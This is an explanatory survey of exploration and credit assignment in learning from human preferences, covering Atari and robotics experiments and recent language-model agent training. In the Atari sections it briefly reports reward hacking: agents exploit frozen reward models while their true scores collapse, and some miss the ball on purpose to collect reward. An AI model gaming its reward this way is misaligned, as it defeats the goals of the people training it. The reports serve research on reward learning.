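# Exploration and credit assignment in learning from preferences, from simulated robots to language model agents

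## What are exploration and credit assignment when the only feedback is a comparison?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and shifts towards those that earned more. For many tasks nobody knows how to write down the reward. However, a person who could not define a good backflip or a helpful answer in code can still usually tell which of two attempts is better. Since the early 2010s researchers have trained agents on judgements of this kind, called preference feedback, first in games and simulated robotics and later in language models. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or, in the older robotics literature, preference-based reinforcement learning.

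Any agent that learns by trial and error has to try varied enough behaviour to find something good, which is the problem of exploration. The training procedure then has to identify which actions were responsible for the result, which is the problem of credit assignment. Both problems take an unusual form when the only feedback is that one stretch of behaviour was better than another.

### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

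At each step $t$, an agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment, takes an action $a_t$, and may receive a reward $r_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. Here it is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that outputs a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the full record of what the agent observed and did in one attempt at a task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) uses a thermostat as a minimal example. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first the policy switches the heater on and off more or less at random, but over many attempts it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

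The return from step $t$ is the sum of rewards from that step onward, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value $V(s)$ is the current policy's expected return from state $s$, and a critic is a second network that predicts it. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better that action is than the policy's average from the same state.

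Most of the methods that matter here improve the policy by following the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the policy's expected return, and $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so that it rises fastest. $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}$ is an average over trajectories $\tau$ that the policy produces. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the action at step $t$ more probable. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative $A_t$ reverses the move. The gradient contains no environment terms because a trajectory's probability is a product of policy terms and environment terms, and only the policy terms depend on $\theta$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits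 the theorem to Sutton and colleagues in 2000. Its classic implementation is Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992, which uses the return of a sampled trajectory in place of $A_t$.

The formula averages over the policy's own trajectories, so an action the policy never tries contributes nothing, however good it would have been. Exploration is the problem of getting the policy to try such actions. Credit assignment is the problem of giving each action the right $A_t$.

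Minsky described the trouble with $A_t$ in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. It gives the example of a small maze with two actions in every state and a reward of 1 at one of the exits, where the first choice alone decides whether the agent gets the reward. The later actions in a successful attempt deserve no credit, but training on the raw return reinforces all of them equally because they also come before the reward. Under a random policy, the expected return is ½ before the first choice and stays at 1 after the right choice, so a perfect critic would give the right first action an advantage of ½ and the later actions an advantage of 0. But a critic has to learn those values from the same scarce rewards.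 *SpikeCredit* (2026) describes the difficulty as one of ambiguity, since many different step-by-step explanations fit the same result when reward is sparse.

### Putting a reward model between the judge and the agent

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which a comparison does not supply. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the scheme that most later work follows. A person watches two segments, which are short clips of the policy's trajectories, and picks the better one. A reward model, a network that assigns a number $\hat r(s,a)$ to every step, is fitted to the person's choices so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on $\hat r$ as if the environment had supplied it. Comparison, reward fitting and policy training all run at the same time, so the person keeps judging new behaviour.

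The link between step rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Let $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ be the sums of the predicted step rewards over segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The model assumes that the judge prefers the first with probability

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}, \qquad \hat R_i = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^i, a_t^i)$$

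If two clips have equal total reward, the judge prefers each with probability one half, and if one total is higher by 3, the judge prefers that clip with probability about 95%. Chess ratings convert rating differences into expected results in much the same way. The rewards are summed without discounting, which assumes that the judge does not care when in the clip the good part happens.

Credit assignment now happens twice. First, the reward model has to split a judgment about a whole segment into rewards for single steps. Then the policy gradient has to credit those rewards to the earlier actions that made them possible. Suppose a robot opens a drawer, takes out a cup and sets it on a table, and the judge prefers clips in which the cup lands on the table. The fitted reward model should assign a high reward to the step where the cup touches down. The return and the critic then have to assign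 credit for opening the drawer, which happened perhaps hundreds of steps earlier and in no clip that the judge saw.

### What one comparison can teach

Splitting the verdict is harder than it looks, and a short derivation shows why. Say that the judge preferred $\sigma^1$. The loss for this comparison, which is the quantity that training drives down, is $L = -\log P$, with $P$ the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge actually made. Write $\Delta = \hat R_1 - \hat R_2$. Since $dP/d\Delta = P(1-P)$,

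$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\frac{1}{P} \cdot P(1-P) = -(1-P)$$

Each predicted reward in the preferred segment enters $\Delta$ exactly once, with a coefficient of 1. So for every step $t$ of that segment

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)} = -(1-P)$$

and for every step of the rejected segment the same expression with a plus sign. The step number appears nowhere on the right-hand side. If the model began with even odds, training pushes up the reward of the decisive step with a force of 0.5, and pushes up the reward of every idle or clumsy step around it with a force of 0.5 as well. If the model already gave the right answer a 95% chance, all of them get 0.05. Refinements to the formula do not help much: Christiano and colleagues also allow for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the size of the push and leaves it equal across steps. Any loss that sees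 only the total will behave like this.

A single comparison therefore cannot single out a step. What can is variation across many comparisons, together with the fact that one network, with shared parameters $\phi$, produces all the step rewards. In terms of those parameters the gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi L = -(1-P)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\phi \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) - \sum_t \nabla_\phi \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)\right]$$

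Steps that look alike in both clips contribute nearly equal terms, which cancel. If both clips show the robot arm reaching for the cup but only the preferred one shows it closing its grip, reaching gets almost no credit and gripping gets most of it. If the arm's elbow was also raised only in the preferred clip, raising the elbow shares the credit until another comparison includes a raised elbow without a grip, or a grip without a raised elbow. If the policy always raises its elbow when it grips, and only then, more comparisons of its behaviour cannot separate the two effects. The reward model's ability to assign credit depends on how varied the agent's behaviour is, so credit assignment is partly an exploration problem.

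Some ambiguities remain however many comparisons are collected. Adding the same constant to every step reward changes no comparison between clips of equal length. But in a task where attempts can vary in length, a positive constant rewards the agent for taking longer, and a negative one rewards it for finishing quickly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that in such tasks, preferences based on summed reward do not guarantee recovery of an equivalent reward function, even from unlimited comparisons. Recovery is also not guaranteed when judges make no random errors, or when clips are a single step long.

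In the same work, Knox and colleagues question whether people judge a clip by its summed reward. Imagine two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall and the clip ends before the impact. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher summed reward, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash happens after the first ends, yet most viewers would surely choose the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available, summed over the clip. Regret predicted human choices better than summed reward did in a grid-world task they ran. One grid world is thin evidence for a general claim about people, but the car example is persuasive.

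If they are right, the work is divided differently between the two stages of credit assignment. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when judges go by regret but the formula assumes summed reward, the usual fitting procedure learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, which is the advantage of each action under the best possible policy. That function already includes the long-run consequences of each action. An agent could take the highest-scoring action in every state without a policy gradient to pass credit back, because the judge already accounted for those consequences when she recognised a good decision. This is demanding for the judge, who must know good decisions when she sees them. Errors in the approximation can also do damage where a loop of behaviour that ends where it began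 adds up to a positive score. Summed reward remains the most common assumption, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), partly because it is simpler to use and so much research builds on it.

### Exploring the environment and exploring the judge

Exploration also has two parts. The agent has to find out which states it can reach and what its actions do there. The training process has to find out what the judge wants by showing her informative pairs to compare. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) distinguish these two searches and point out that an agent can generate trajectories mostly on its own, while every comparison takes up a person's time.

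An agent can explore its environment well without finding out what the judge prefers, and the reverse can also happen. It may have explored all of a simulated room but shown the judge only slight variations on one shuffling walk, so nobody has learned whether she would like a run. Or it may already be clear that the judge wants a backflip, but the agent has never tried a movement that takes it off the ground.

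An artificial task shows how bad the second case can get. Success takes ten correct moves in a row, with four choices at each move, and one wrong move ends the attempt. The agent receives an outcome reward, a single score at the end of the trajectory, of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability $(1/4)^{10}$, or about once in a million attempts. With a thousand attempts per update, a batch has about a 0.1% chance of containing any successes. If it contains none, all the returns are zero, so the advantages are also zero and the policy does not change.

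Comparisons don't solve the problem if the judge cares only about reaching the goal. All but about two pairs in a million then consist of two failures, and the judge can sensibly say only that they are equally bad. The 2017 scheme counts a tie as half a preference each way, so fitting it only pulls the two predicted totals together. Christiano and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in Atari games with sparse rewards, where a simulated judge often compared two clips that both contained no reward. They note that ties stay informative as long as they are not too common, and that ties never made up a large majority of their data, but nearly all comparisons in the ten-move task would be ties.

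A judge who recognises partial progress makes the problem much easier. Three quarters of random attempts fail at the first move, but in about 40% of random pairs one attempt gets further than the other, and a preference for that one is evidence about the early moves. Once the policy has learned the first move, it reaches the second every time, so the one-in-a-million problem becomes ten problems with odds of one in four. This is the best argument for comparisons over a bare success signal, but it depends on the judge knowing what progress looks like, which she may not in a maze without a map or a proof that could go several ways. Even when she does, comparing two failures gives almost no information about the goal itself. Until some attempt gets as far as move nine, the reward model has no data about move ten, and its score for that move is a guess generalised from earlier ones.

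### Whether the problems return, and what kind of evidence there is

Those odds apply to an agent that starts from scratch, as agents in games and simulated robotics did. RLHF for language models starts from a pretrained network with many abilities and, as Lambert describes it, usually scores a complete response as if it were one action. If the starting policy picks the correct move nine times in ten, it completes the ten-move task in 35% of attempts, and random exploration is enough. But developers now train language models as agents that browse the web, run code and call other software. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the length of their trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns, where a turn is one output of the model, usually ending in a tool call or message, together with the environment's reply. Over 100 moves, the same nine-in-ten policy would succeed about once in 38,000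 attempts. Success is more likely in real tasks, because an agent can often notice a mistake and repair it. Whether training models to act over long sequences makes exploration and credit assignment central difficulties again, or whether pretraining has dealt with them for good, depends in large part on how much more likely.

Much of the recent evidence comes from training that uses verifiable rewards instead of preferences. A verifiable reward is an outcome reward computed by a check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, without anyone judging quality. Lambert treats this training as separate from preference tuning and newer. Zhang links its rise to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers found that a correct-or-incorrect signal on mathematics problems could produce long chains of reasoning without a reward model.

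A verifiable reward removes half of each problem. The agent doesn't have to learn what a judge wants, and there is no need to fit a reward model that splits a verdict into step rewards. The agent still has to find successful behaviour, which is harder under a pass-or-fail check than under a judge who can recognise progress, because a near miss and gibberish both score zero. The algorithm also still has to work out which actions caused the result, and common algorithms barely attempt this. Zhang notes that REINFORCE and GRPO, a popular method that works without a critic, give the same advantage to every token (the word fragments that a language model outputs one at a time). An agent that fails to explore under a verifiable reward might therefore have succeeded with a judge who could rank its failures. Nobody has yet tested whether, in cases where credit assignment succeeds under a verifiable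 reward, a reward model could have extracted the same information from comparisons.

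## How hard were the two problems for agents that started from nothing?

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on seven Atari games. Every policy started as a network with random parameters, so at first the simulated robots flailed and the game players pressed buttons at random. Each task had a standard reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. To remove clues to the reward, they blanked out the score on the Atari screen and did not end an attempt when a robot fell over, because ending it can teach an agent that falling is bad.

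The judges were mostly contractors, who read a short description of the task and then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers also used a simulated judge, a program that always chose the clip with more true reward.

### What a few hours of comparisons taught

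With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the simulated judge's to equally efficient, except in the Ant task, where a four-legged robot has to walk. People did clearly better there, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

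More surprisingly, agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from the simulated judge did slightly better than agents given the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. If so, its failure to isolate the decisive step helped, because the agent got its reward earlier and the policy gradient had to pass credit back over fewer steps.

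None of this needed a special exploration method. The researchers used standard settings for their reinforcement learning algorithms, except that in the robotics tasks they adjusted the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. They wanted more exploration because the reward model kept changing during training. Random movement was probably enough because the true rewards in these tasks are simple functions of distance, position and speed. If the goal is to move right, one of two randomly moving robots will usually have moved slightly further right, and a judge can see which one from the first comparison.

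In the best-known result, a one-legged robot called the hopper learned to do repeated backflips, a behaviour with no standard reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, and that OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip. The researchers, who knew what the algorithm needed, judged the backflips themselves. Others have reproduced part of the work. In the code repository *learning from human preferences*, an agent learned Pong from simulated comparisons and used human comparisons to learn to drive level with other cars in the racing game Enduro.

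The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. With the simulated judge, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Beamrider and Pong. It reached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and it never caught up in Space Invaders or Breakout, although it improved a lot in both. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as the simulated judge's or slightly worse. But in Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of the game may be confusing.

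In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained by human judges beat the one trained on the real score. The player scores by passing other cars, which random play rarely achieves, so A3C, the policy-gradient algorithm used for Atari, had trouble learning the game even from the score. Feedback from the simulated judge did not help. Human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and this solved the exploration problem, although the result comes from only one run.

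In a further test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, when the policy was still playing badly. The resulting reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Clips from early training contained little evidence about winning, and the reward model had no later clips to correct it.

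### Why the length of a clip matters

When Christiano and colleagues replaced clips with single frames in the robotics tasks, performance changed a great deal, and they estimate that matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips were generally much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. Very short clips saved little time because people needed a while to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true.

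Clip length also affects how much of the credit assignment falls to the reward model and how much to the human judge. When the judge evaluates a 25-step Atari clip, the reward model has to divide the credit among 25 steps. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) shows four quite different ways of dividing it over a five-step clip, all of which predict the same preference. Cutting the clip to one step removes the ambiguity but makes the judge's question harder. A single frame of a hopper in mid-air might be the top of a good jump or the start of a fall, so the judge has to predict what comes next to say whether it is good.

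Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, put this trade-off into a formula. Suppose the judge can watch $N$ steps in total, in clips of length $L$, and partly bases her verdict on how well she expects the agent to do after the clip ends. Let $\nu$ be the largest error in that expectation. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

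The first term grows with $L$ because the same viewing time covers fewer clips. The second shrinks because a longer clip shows more of what happens, and the judge's guess about the rest is discounted more heavily. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going from one step to 50 makes the first term about seven times larger and cuts the second by about 39%. In a simulated running task, Assmus and colleagues tried clips of 5 to 40 steps and found that the best length rose with the total viewing time, as the formula predicts. They used a simulated judge and an algorithm without a reward model, and they assume that judges look beyond the end of the clip, which the 2017 instructions told people not to do. The test therefore supports the trade-off but doesn't show which length would have been best for Christiano's contractors.

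*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result for judges who give each segment a thumbs up or down. It divides a trajectory of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and bounds how much reward the agent loses while it learns. The bound contains the factor $e^{H r_{\max}/2m}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. If $H r_{\max}$ is 12, the factor is about 400 for one verdict on the whole trajectory and about 4.5 for four verdicts on quarters of it. Longer segments make the factor larger because their total reward can be so high or low that the verdict is almost certain, whatever any single action contributed. If the judge instead reports each segment's total reward as a number, the number of segments hardly matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026)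 found the same contrast in experiments with 1 to 24 segments.

Comparisons should suffer less from this, since two long clips of similar quality can still have similar totals. Knox and colleagues tested segments of 1 to 20 steps with computer-generated preferences, and longer segments improved learning in most experiments but not all. The best length seems to depend on the task, the judge and the budget.

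### Atari with and without demonstrations

A year later, several of the same researchers took on games where random play finds almost nothing. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) named two problems with learning from preferences alone. Random exploration covers too little of the game to give the judge varied clips, and comparisons supply only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time.

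The second figure is easy to check. Ignoring ties, a choice between two clips carries at most one bit. Ibarz and colleagues count 750 comparisons an hour, so the comparisons provide at most 750 bits an hour. They observed error rates of 5 to 10% in human judges, which would reduce that maximum to between 400 and 535 bits. A person playing the game provides information much faster, since a demonstration records about 15 actions a second, each chosen from 18 possible actions.

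Ibarz and colleagues therefore had the agent imitate an expert before it practised. The demonstrations and the algorithm, DQfD, came from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). DQfD is based on DQN, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best one. DQfD also stores the expert's play in memory and continues training the network to value the expert's actions above the alternatives. In some runs, the researchers generated extra comparisons automatically by labelling clips of the expert as preferred to clips of the agent's early play.

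The experiment covered nine games. Six came from the 2017 work, and the researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because exploration in them is hard. Each agent played for 50 million steps, with about 1,100 to 6,800 comparisons. A person would need about nine hours to complete the full schedule of comparisons. The five demonstration games of Montezuma's Revenge last about 20 minutes in total.

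Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Hero, more comparisons did not help unless the agent also had demonstrations. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons did better than agents with all the comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement. The table gives scores for these games and Enduro with the full schedule and the simulated judge. The figures for preferences with demonstrations include the automatic comparisons.

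| Game | Expert's average | Preferences alone | Preferences and demonstrations | True score and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more comparisons | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |

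Demonstrations helped by getting the agent to parts of the game where it could score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room full of hazards before scoring any points, so most comparisons of an untrained agent's clips are ties. An agent that imitates an expert scores some points, and comparisons of its clips start to be informative. It still performed far below the expert. In Private Eye, adding preferences to imitation seriously hurt performance until the researchers included the automatic comparisons.

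Demonstrations lowered performance in Enduro because the expert played badly. Agents without demonstrations soon did better, while DQfD kept pulling the policy back towards the expert's choices. Phasing out the imitation during training raised the Enduro score but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still depended on the expert. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference.

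Ibarz and colleagues also returned to the question raised by the endless Pong rallies, this time with good reward models. They froze the models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found ways to raise the predicted reward while their real scores collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to credit assignment, because the models matched the true score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. When comparisons continued during training, judges could mark such tricks as bad soon after they appeared.

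### How much of the difficulty came from preferences?

Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were already hard for agents that learned from the game's score, before anyone replaced the score with comparisons. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* lists both among the hardest Atari games for exploration and recommends demonstrations "in place of smarter exploration". Before that work, the best published scores in both games came from agents that received a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. Demonstrations do not solve the problem in every game, though. The method in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) learned that game well from one recording but did much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall.

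The choice of algorithm mattered too. With a simulated judge and no demonstrations, the A3C agent of 2017 scored zero in Enduro, while the DQN agent of 2018 scored about 1,600. A3C did better in Beamrider, scoring 10,000 to DQN's 3,000. An agent's failure to explore a game is therefore weak evidence about the game, unless several algorithms fail in the same way.

Most of the 2018 runs used the simulated judge, which limits what they can show about people. Unlike the human judges in Enduro in 2017, that judge cannot reward an agent for getting closer to its first point. The human judges in Ibarz and colleagues' runs tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This led to what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a fruitless behaviour because the reward model scored it highly. In Montezuma's Revenge,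 judges also punished deaths, which the real score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing on purpose and getting an easy hit after the restart.

These are credit assignment errors by the judge, who rewarded a step that usually leads to success and got an agent that pursued the step for its own sake. But all the human-judged runs of 2018 started from demonstrations. Nobody in either project tried to teach Montezuma's Revenge to a randomly initialised agent with a person rewarding each bit of progress, so the failure of preferences alone in that game was observed only with a judge that recognises nothing but points.

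## How did robotics researchers try to solve them?

Demonstrations helped some Atari agents progress where preferences alone had failed, but they require someone who can perform the task, and few people can operate a four-legged robot joint by joint. Robotics researchers therefore also looked for ways to learn more from the comparisons. Wirth and colleagues, who call temporal credit assignment a key problem, sort the methods that existed by 2017 by what the algorithm learns from the judge.

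Some algorithms learn the long-term value of states from a judge, who compares two states by how well things should go from each. The agent then picks the action that leads to the state with the highest value. As with verdicts based on regret, the judge has to do the credit assignment, and the agent still has to know which state each action leads to.

Other algorithms learn to give a whole trajectory a single score based on a few features, such as how close a robot arm came to an obstacle. They search directly for a policy whose trajectories score well, so they don't have to assign credit to individual steps. In most of these methods, though, a person has to choose the right features in advance.

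A reward learned for every step, as Christiano and colleagues did, carries over more easily to new environments because it does not depend on how the environment responds to actions. The approach assumes that the judge's verdict can be divided into step rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot knocks over a glass and then turns its camera away. The judge remembers the glass and rates the later steps poorly, but nothing in the robot's observations during those steps explains the low rating, so the reward model may attach the penalty to whatever happens to be in view.

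Most of the methods in the survey explored through randomness in the agent's choices and assumed that this would also show the judge enough variety. A few steered the agent towards behaviour it was uncertain about, which worked better in small problems but scaled badly. Two methods let the judge help with exploration, either by picking out any state the robot had passed through and expressing a preference about it, or by correcting a trajectory, which counted as a preference for the corrected version.

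### Rewards for new behaviour

A robot's random movements can be so incoherent that a judge has no idea which of two clips is better. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the robot practise alone before anyone compares anything. For about 10,000 steps its only reward is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among the states in the robot's stored experience, and the bars denote the distance between the two. A robot that has crouched a thousand times gets a small bonus for crouching again, because the new state has close neighbours, but a large one the first time it lands on its back. The sum of the bonuses over the visited states tracks an estimate of their entropy, which is high when the robot spreads its time over many different states. By the end of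 this phase, the robot should have a varied set of movements for the judge to compare.

The method also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues had chosen algorithms that learn only from the policy's recent behaviour, because the reward model keeps changing and stored rewards go out of date. Lee and colleagues keep the robot's past experience and recompute every stored reward each time they update the reward model, so new comparisons can change what the agent learns from all its earlier behaviour. For example, a stumble that the first reward model scored at 0.8 might score −0.3 after another fifty comparisons, and the agent then learns from it again with the new score.

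With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge (usually called a scripted teacher in robotics papers), PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks: a running cheetah, a walking two-legged robot and a walking four-legged one. Lee and colleagues also reran the 2017 method with a newer algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 comparisons, it fell short of that algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. PEBBLE used no fewer comparisons than the 2017 experiments did, but the tasks were different, so the rerun is the fairer test.

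In tests on the four-legged robot, recomputing the stored rewards improved performance significantly, and solitary practice improved it further. Practice also helped the 2017 method in both walking tasks. For the four-legged robot, asking the judge about pairs whose outcome the reward model could not predict, or for which several reward models gave conflicting predictions, worked better than choosing pairs at random. In the two easier tasks, random pairs worked just as well.

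Lee and colleagues acted as the human judges in a few smaller tests. They taught the hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, where the 2017 experiment had used 900. They also used 200 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after it had earned the maximum score on a hand-written reward by walking on one. Because the judges knew the method well, these tests are weak evidence of what an ordinary user could teach a robot.

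PEBBLE's bonus takes no account of the judge. A robot arm could earn it by throwing a block in a hundred new directions, long after the comparisons had made clear that she dislikes throwing. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore pay the agent for uncertainty about her preferences. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Where the comparisons contain enough evidence, the models should agree, and elsewhere they tend to differ. The agent's reward is

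$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t \, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

where $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ is the average of the three predictions and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ is their standard deviation. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and decays, so that the agent gradually stops exploring and concentrates on what the judge seems to want. With the slowest decay that Liang and colleagues tried, it halves about every 69,000 steps.

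They added RUNE to PEBBLE in Meta-World, again with a simulated judge. Other exploration bonuses, including one for new states, also made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE helped more. RUNE raised the average success rate at closing a door from 80% to 100% with 500 comparisons, and at unlocking a door from 64% to 80% with 2,500. But each of these figures is an average over only five runs. The 80% for closing a door has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is exactly what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce, so a single unlucky run could account for the whole difference on that task.

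*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) adds to the doubt. It compared RUNE with plain PEBBLE, scoring each relative to an agent trained on the true reward. In Meta-World, RUNE averaged 0.53 and PEBBLE 0.56. In locomotion tasks, the figures were 0.49 and 0.48. Rewarding an agent for uncertainty about the judge's preferences is a sensible idea, but it does not seem to help reliably.

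### Finding the steps that mattered

Early attempts at credit assignment often relied on strong assumptions instead of evidence. Wirth and colleagues describe one method that looks for states that occur in both trajectories of a comparison and estimates the probability that the action taken there decided the preference. A later version needs fewer comparisons because it assumes that every step contributed equally, but that assumption is false in many tasks.

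*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes Dueling Posterior Sampling, a method by Novoseller and colleagues that keeps track of the ambiguity. The algorithm maintains two probability distributions, one over how the environment might behave and one over the step rewards the judge might have in mind. In each round it draws two samples, each with an environment and a reward function, computes the best policy for each sample, and runs both policies. The judge compares the resulting trajectories, and the algorithm updates its distributions.

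This procedure ties credit assignment to exploration. If the robot arm always raises its elbow when it grips a cup, some sampled reward functions will credit the grip and others mainly the elbow. Eventually the algorithm samples one that mainly credits the elbow, the arm raises its elbow without gripping anything, and the algorithm learns from the judge's verdict which movement deserves the credit.

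Novoseller and colleagues also proved a limit on the reward that the agent loses while learning. Over $N$ rounds of $h$ steps each, in an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the loss eventually grows no faster than

$$|S|\sqrt{2|A|\,N h \log |A|}$$

Because this bound grows with the square root of $N$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But the bound is also proportional to the number of states, so going from 100 states to 10,000 makes it a hundred times larger. Abdelkareem and colleagues also note that the complexity of getting the two distributions to converge rises exponentially with the length of an attempt. The result shows that an algorithm can assign credit from comparisons alone in a small, finite environment, but it gives little reason to expect the same for a robot with continuous joint angles and long tasks.

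Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, change the formula that links rewards to preferences. Instead of scoring each step on its own and counting all steps equally, they use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which produces a reward $\hat r_t$ from everything in the clip up to step $t$ and an importance weight $w_t$ from the clip as a whole. The probability that the judge prefers clip $\sigma^1$ becomes

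$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\sum_t w_t^1 \hat r_t^1}}{e^{\sum_t w_t^1 \hat r_t^1} + e^{\sum_t w_t^2 \hat r_t^2}}, \qquad \sum_t w_t^i = 1$$

The earlier derivation, repeated with the weights held fixed, now gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r_t^1} = -(1-P)\, w_t^1$$

so a single comparison no longer pushes every step equally hard. Suppose the model starts at even odds and puts 60% of the weight in a 100-step clip on one moment. That step gets a push of 0.3, and each of the others gets about 0.002. But the network has to learn the weights from the same verdicts as the rewards. The new formula makes uneven credit possible without supplying any new evidence about where the credit belongs. The weights also affect only the fitting of the reward model, since the policy then trains on $\hat r_t$ alone.

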